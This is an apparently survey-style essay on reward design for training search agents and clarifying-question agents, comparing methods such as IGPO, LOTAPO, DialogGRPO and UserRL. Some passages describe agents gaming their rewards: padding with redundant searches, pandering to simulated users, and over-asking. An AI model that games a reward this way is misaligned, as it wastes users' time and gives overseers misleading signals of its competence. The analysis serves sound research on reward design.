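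In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared four methods, none of them their own. They rebuilt the methods in the same code and trained them on the same 9,000 questions. The method that rewarded only the final answer had the best average in three of five settings. The table compares it with IGPO. "Native" means the tool-call format the model had already learned, and "custom" means a format described in the prompt.

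| Model and format | Outcome reward: correct | IGPO: correct | Outcome reward: searches | IGPO: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5% | 49.1% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, custom | 42.4% | 42.9% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2% | 33.8% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, custom | 39.6% | 38.1% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, custom | 45.5% | 29.7% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

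Other comparisons favor IGPO. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* that IGPO averaged 36.3% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.5% for an outcome reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 41.7% for IGPO and 38.4% for the outcome reward. In *LOTAPO* (2026), IGPO led by one point. Results range from a lead of almost four points to a deficit of sixteen, so the choice of model and the details of training seem to matter more than whether the trainer rewards the agent for information.

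### Where the measurement goes wrong

Zhao and colleagues attribute IGPO's worst result to Qwen2.5-7B-Base's poor instruction following, which made the model's probability for the correct answer a noisy measure of what a search had found. The model ended up making exactly one search per question. The reward is thus least reliable for weak models, which are also the most likely to fail every attempt and so have the most to gain from it.

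A designer can measure the gain without using the model's probabilities. In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026) check whether the retrieved passages contain the words of the correct answer. They count only the best search in each attempt, so repeating a successful search earns no extra reward. But a passage can contain the right words by coincidence, and a useful passage may not contain them.

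Timing also causes errors in how searches are credited. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. The first search finds the director's name, which may barely change the probability of the right town. The second finds the town and gets credit for the whole gain. A search that only rules out another film with the same title may look equally worthless, though without it the agent might have looked up the wrong director.

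IGPO's discounted sum passes some later credit back to the first search. After the attempt, LOTAPO removes one search at a time from the record and measures how much the correct answer's probability changes. It beat IGPO on all seven sets of questions, by 5.3 points on average. However, if two searches found the same fact, removing either one changes the probability little, so both may look useless.

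Rewarding the gain can also count the same evidence twice, as MRT's progress bonus does. An agent rewarded for both the gain and the final score would make a lookup worth 0.3 even if 0.5 were deducted for it, because the 0.3 counts twice. Splitting one search into five smaller ones doesn't earn more, since the intermediate values cancel when the gains are added. IGPO's rescaling prevents that cancellation by subtracting the group's average, which can also turn a small positive gain into a penalty.

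*TIPS* (Xie et al.) avoids counting rewards twice by using potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A teacher model supplies the probabilities used for shaping. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of exact answers by 11.8% relative to PPO.

Zhang and colleagues use the gain to guide exploration and mostly keep it out of the reward. Their training program is more likely to continue promising half-finished attempts, and it rewards completed attempts for their final answers. Accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with the strongest rival method for the smaller model and 1.8 points higher for the larger one.

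### Searches that only look busy

In the first row of Zhao and colleagues' table, IGPO made 74% more searches than the outcome-only method, with about the same accuracy. In a more detailed analysis of that model on 2,000 other questions, IGPO found more of the documents needed (43% compared with 37%) and answered slightly more questions correctly. Its searches also overlapped more (40% compared with 4%), but training explains little of that overlap because the untrained model's rate was already 36% in the matching test.

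Developers have tried several ways to discourage padding. IG-Search ignores very small gains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, describes a search agent that loses reward for each tool call and for near-duplicate queries. The agent also earns a limited reward when the words of its answer appear in the passages it retrieved, a rule meant to stop it answering from memory.

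*LexiHorizon* puts a condition on its search bonus so that an agent isn't rewarded for searches that end in failure. But this means a good search followed by a reasoning error earns nothing, even though an information-gain reward was supposed to help in that case. The condition suits an agent that already answers many questions correctly better than one that still fails most of them.

### When to ask before acting

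The evidence an agent needs is sometimes in a person's head. Suppose the lookup in the running example is a question to the user, and the agent must then take action A or action B. A right action earns 1 point and a wrong one costs K points. Acting at once earns 0.6 − 0.4K on average, and asking first earns 0.9 − 0.1K. The question is therefore worth

(0.9 − 0.1K) − (0.6 − 0.4K) = 0.3(1 + K)

before subtracting the cost of the interruption. If the interruption costs 0.5, the agent should act at once when K is 0, because the question is worth only 0.3. It should ask when K is 1 and the question is worth 0.6. When K is 9, the question is worth 3 points.

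An agent trained with no penalty for errors will learn to ask too rarely for high-stakes work. With an error penalty K of 0 and an interruption penalty of 0.5, it learns to act when it is 60% confident. If its owner then uses it on work where K is 9, it loses 2.5 points per decision compared with an agent that asks, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The same sum gives a rule for other levels of confidence. If a reply always raises the chance of success to 90% and an interruption costs c, the agent should ask when its confidence is below

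0.9 − c/(1 + K).

With c at 0.5, this threshold is 40% when K is 0 and 85% when K is 9.

Information-gain rewards don't supply the missing K, the penalty for a wrong action, because they depend on the agent's uncertainty and ignore the stakes. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of A and can ask a question that settles it. The average information gain is 0.095 whether the task is naming an animal or deleting a database. But the value of the question is 0.05(1 + K), which is 5 points if a wrong action loses 99 points.

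*InfoPO* proposes rewarding a turn when the user's reply changes what the agent is likely to do next, which comes closer to the reason for asking. But a misleading reply also changes the agent's behaviour, and a change that prevents a serious mistake does not necessarily get a larger reward than one that prevents a trivial mistake.

### Training models to ask

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question users about writing tasks. The tasks came from professionals in 25 fields and included a plan for teaching mathematics to a Year 2 class. The researchers showed the model the goal and the basic facts, but hid the recommended procedure and the required format.

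A second model played the user and had access to the hidden parts. For each question, it listed the hidden sentences it would use to reply. The question earned 1 point if it listed any and 0 otherwise. After up to five questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and a judge model checked it against requirements taken from the hidden format.

The documents met 65% of the requirements when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 51% for GPT-4o. Training the model to imitate invented conversations lowered the figure to 46%. Three people compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. For outlines of the final document, they preferred the trained model's 50% of the time and o3-mini's 22% of the time.

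The reward is crude: a vague question gets the same reward as a precise one, and the published formula doesn't penalize asking about a sentence the user has already revealed. Some of the trained model's questions also look odd. It asked the teacher, "How can I structure lesson plans to build on existing knowledge", which is the problem the teacher wanted help with. The simulated user could answer because it had been given the recommended procedure, but a real teacher who had never written one down might not be able to. The human ratings don't show whether real users could answer such questions, because the judges rated how inspiring a question would be in a brainstorming session and did not have to answer it.

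In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight settings with simulated users, including travel booking, persuasion and a guessing game. They trained small models on five settings and tested them on all eight. Each setting gives points for progress, such as uncovering a preference, but a clarifying question that only narrows the possibilities may earn none. When the researchers rewarded only the turns that earned points, training quickly collapsed.

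Their best scheme gave every turn in an attempt the same credit and scored the whole attempt by adding up its points, counting later points for less. With this scheme, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.565, compared with 0.508 for a plain sum. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.527, compared with 0.466. In most of these settings the agent could not do well without interacting, so the discount mainly favoured asking the most useful questions first.

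### Looking beyond the next reply

A question that reveals two minor details may be worth less than one that reveals the user's goal and so helps the agent ask a better next question. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward should account for this.

The researchers began with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that were complete enough to use. They removed the goal, or the goal and some of the details, from each request, so they knew what was missing. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" could become a request to "work on" the article. A simulated user revealed a missing item only when asked about it, and deflected irrelevant or repeated questions.

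Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11% of these cases. Model size made no clear difference in the test, though newer models have since replaced several of those tested. In a separate analysis of 5,000 real requests, more than half lacked critical information.

The training method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations in advance. A stronger model that can see the missing items suggests questions at each point, and the simulated user replies. CollabLLM, an earlier method, needs its simulated user to run throughout training. DialogGRPO gives each suggested question a reward with two parts:

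- The immediate part counts the missing items that the reply reveals, up to a limit.
- The lookahead part samples several ways the conversation could continue. It averages how well the final answers cover the user's needs, minus a small charge for every turn.

Training then compares the questions suggested at the same point and favours those with higher rewards. The table gives results for a model with 27 billion parameters. Coverage ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer omits a requirement or invents one.

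| Method | Asks when goal is missing | Asks when goal and details are missing | Asks when request is complete | Coverage, goal and details missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Imitating the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and the two-part reward added a little more. Removing the lookahead part reduced coverage from 0.67 to 0.60, below the level reached by imitation alone. The model still found missing items at almost the same rate (0.84 per turn, down from 0.87), but the information was less useful for the final answer. This is good evidence that an immediate reward for information can favour the wrong questions.

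The habit of asking transferred only in part. On a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 16% of cases, up from 1%. A second model trained the same way asked in 34%.

### Over-asking and obliging simulated users

Needless questions waste people's time, and people who tire of them may stop reading them carefully. The prompt in the table made the model question 43% of users whose requests were already complete, almost as often as it questioned users whose requests were incomplete. A method that uses extra computation to plan its questions interrupted 56% of users with complete requests. Both made the model more likely to ask, but not better at detecting when a question was needed.

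Mo and colleagues give 1 point when an agent correctly chooses between answering, asking and declining, and deduct 0.5 when it chooses wrongly. This scoring treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad, so if the choice is only between answering and asking, the agent should ask when it thinks a question is more likely than not to be necessary. More generally, if a missed question causes a loss of m and a needless one a loss of c, the agent should ask when the probability that a question is necessary is above c/(c + m). If the loss from a missed question is ten times as large as the loss from a needless one, the threshold falls from 50% to 9%.

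Penalties for asking can't prevent a model from pandering to its simulated user by learning what that user rewards instead of what helps people. A simulated user is patient, consistent and always willing to reply. Zhang and colleagues accept that real people change the subject, give partial answers or refuse to explain, so their results are probably an upper limit. Their reward does guard against one kind of pandering. A question earns credit only for information the final answer needs, so a model gains nothing by keeping the simulated user talking or collecting personal details unrelated to the task.

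To guard against overfitting, Qian and colleagues trained models with a user simulated by Qwen3-32B and tested them with one simulated by GPT-4o. The models still did well. Models trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally scored higher, perhaps in part because they had learned the test user's habits.

The researchers also tested two of the games with real people in place of the simulated user. On the guessing game, both models scored 0.78 with real people, up from 0.61 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.56 for the larger one. GPT-4o had mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people gave hints, for example that an event was in the past but not long ago. This is encouraging, but these people were playing a cooperative game, and someone busy at work might give shorter replies than GPT-4o did.

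### When a long plan is safe

An agent that doesn't ask questions or look things up must make assumptions instead, and a long plan can contain many of them. If a plan relies on five independent assumptions that are each 83% likely to be right, it has a 39% chance of working as written.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned all the way to the goal with agents that planned only as far as they could see. In one test, the agent had to find a coin among nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connected. In the other, it had to move an object through a simulated house. Prompts set how far each agent planned, so the study does not show how rewards affect that choice.

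The two approaches reached the goal about equally often. In the coin task, the cautious agents made far fewer failed moves but called the language model more often. When the bold agents had no information about the layout, they saved few calls and made many more failed moves. When they knew, for example, that one room lay west of another 83% of the time, they made about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents. Long plans therefore saved effort only when the agents had good reason for their assumptions.

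The results were less consistent in the house task, where the bold agents failed less often among agents that wrote a formal description for a separate planning program. In the coin task, when the model wrote its own plans, a mixed approach reduced failed moves with hardly any extra calls. It began boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures.

The models treated likely layouts almost as facts. This did no harm in the test because the researchers had calculated the percentages from the same problems the agents had to solve. They did not test wrong or outdated percentages. Failed moves were also harmless because the simulator rejected them and left the agent where it was.

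A check that settles whether a single assumption is right is worthwhile when the penalty for checking is less than (1 − r)F, where r is the probability that the assumption is right and F is the penalty for a failed action. If r is 83%, a check with a penalty of 0.05 is worthwhile when the penalty for failure is more than about 0.3. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend long plans when assumptions are reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website. For a laboratory procedure, they advise checking as the agent goes.

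### Rules for designing the reward

*The document collection should contain the evidence.* Zhao and colleagues found that the standard Wikipedia collection lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The agent rewarded only for its final answers still got about half of those questions right at least once, probably from memory, so training often rewarded a guess that followed a useless search. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six points, more than the differences between training methods.

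*Teaching the skill before rewarding it helps.* In UserRL, models that first learned from example conversations kept improving during reinforcement learning, while those that didn't levelled off early. Imitating good conversations alone produced much of DialogGRPO's improvement.

It makes sense to start with an outcome reward and add a reward for useful information if training stalls. Zhao and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to add the second reward by default. The case for it is stronger when attempts at the same question keep earning identical scores, as they did before GRPO collapsed in Dou's experiment. The model that measures how much the information helps must be good enough to recognise useful evidence.

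A search or question should be judged by what it leads to. The lookahead test supports this for questions to people, and LOTAPO's lead over IGPO supports it for searches.

Training should penalize errors as well as questions. The formula 0.3(1 + K) shows why, but there is little evidence from training. DialogGRPO penalizes each turn, but neither it nor the other two studies of asking varied the penalty for a wrong action. Training should also include complete requests, so that the model can learn when not to ask.

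Testing an agent with a second simulated user before trusting the result can expose habits that suit only the first. Real people are a better test, especially if they have to answer the agent's questions and not just rate them.
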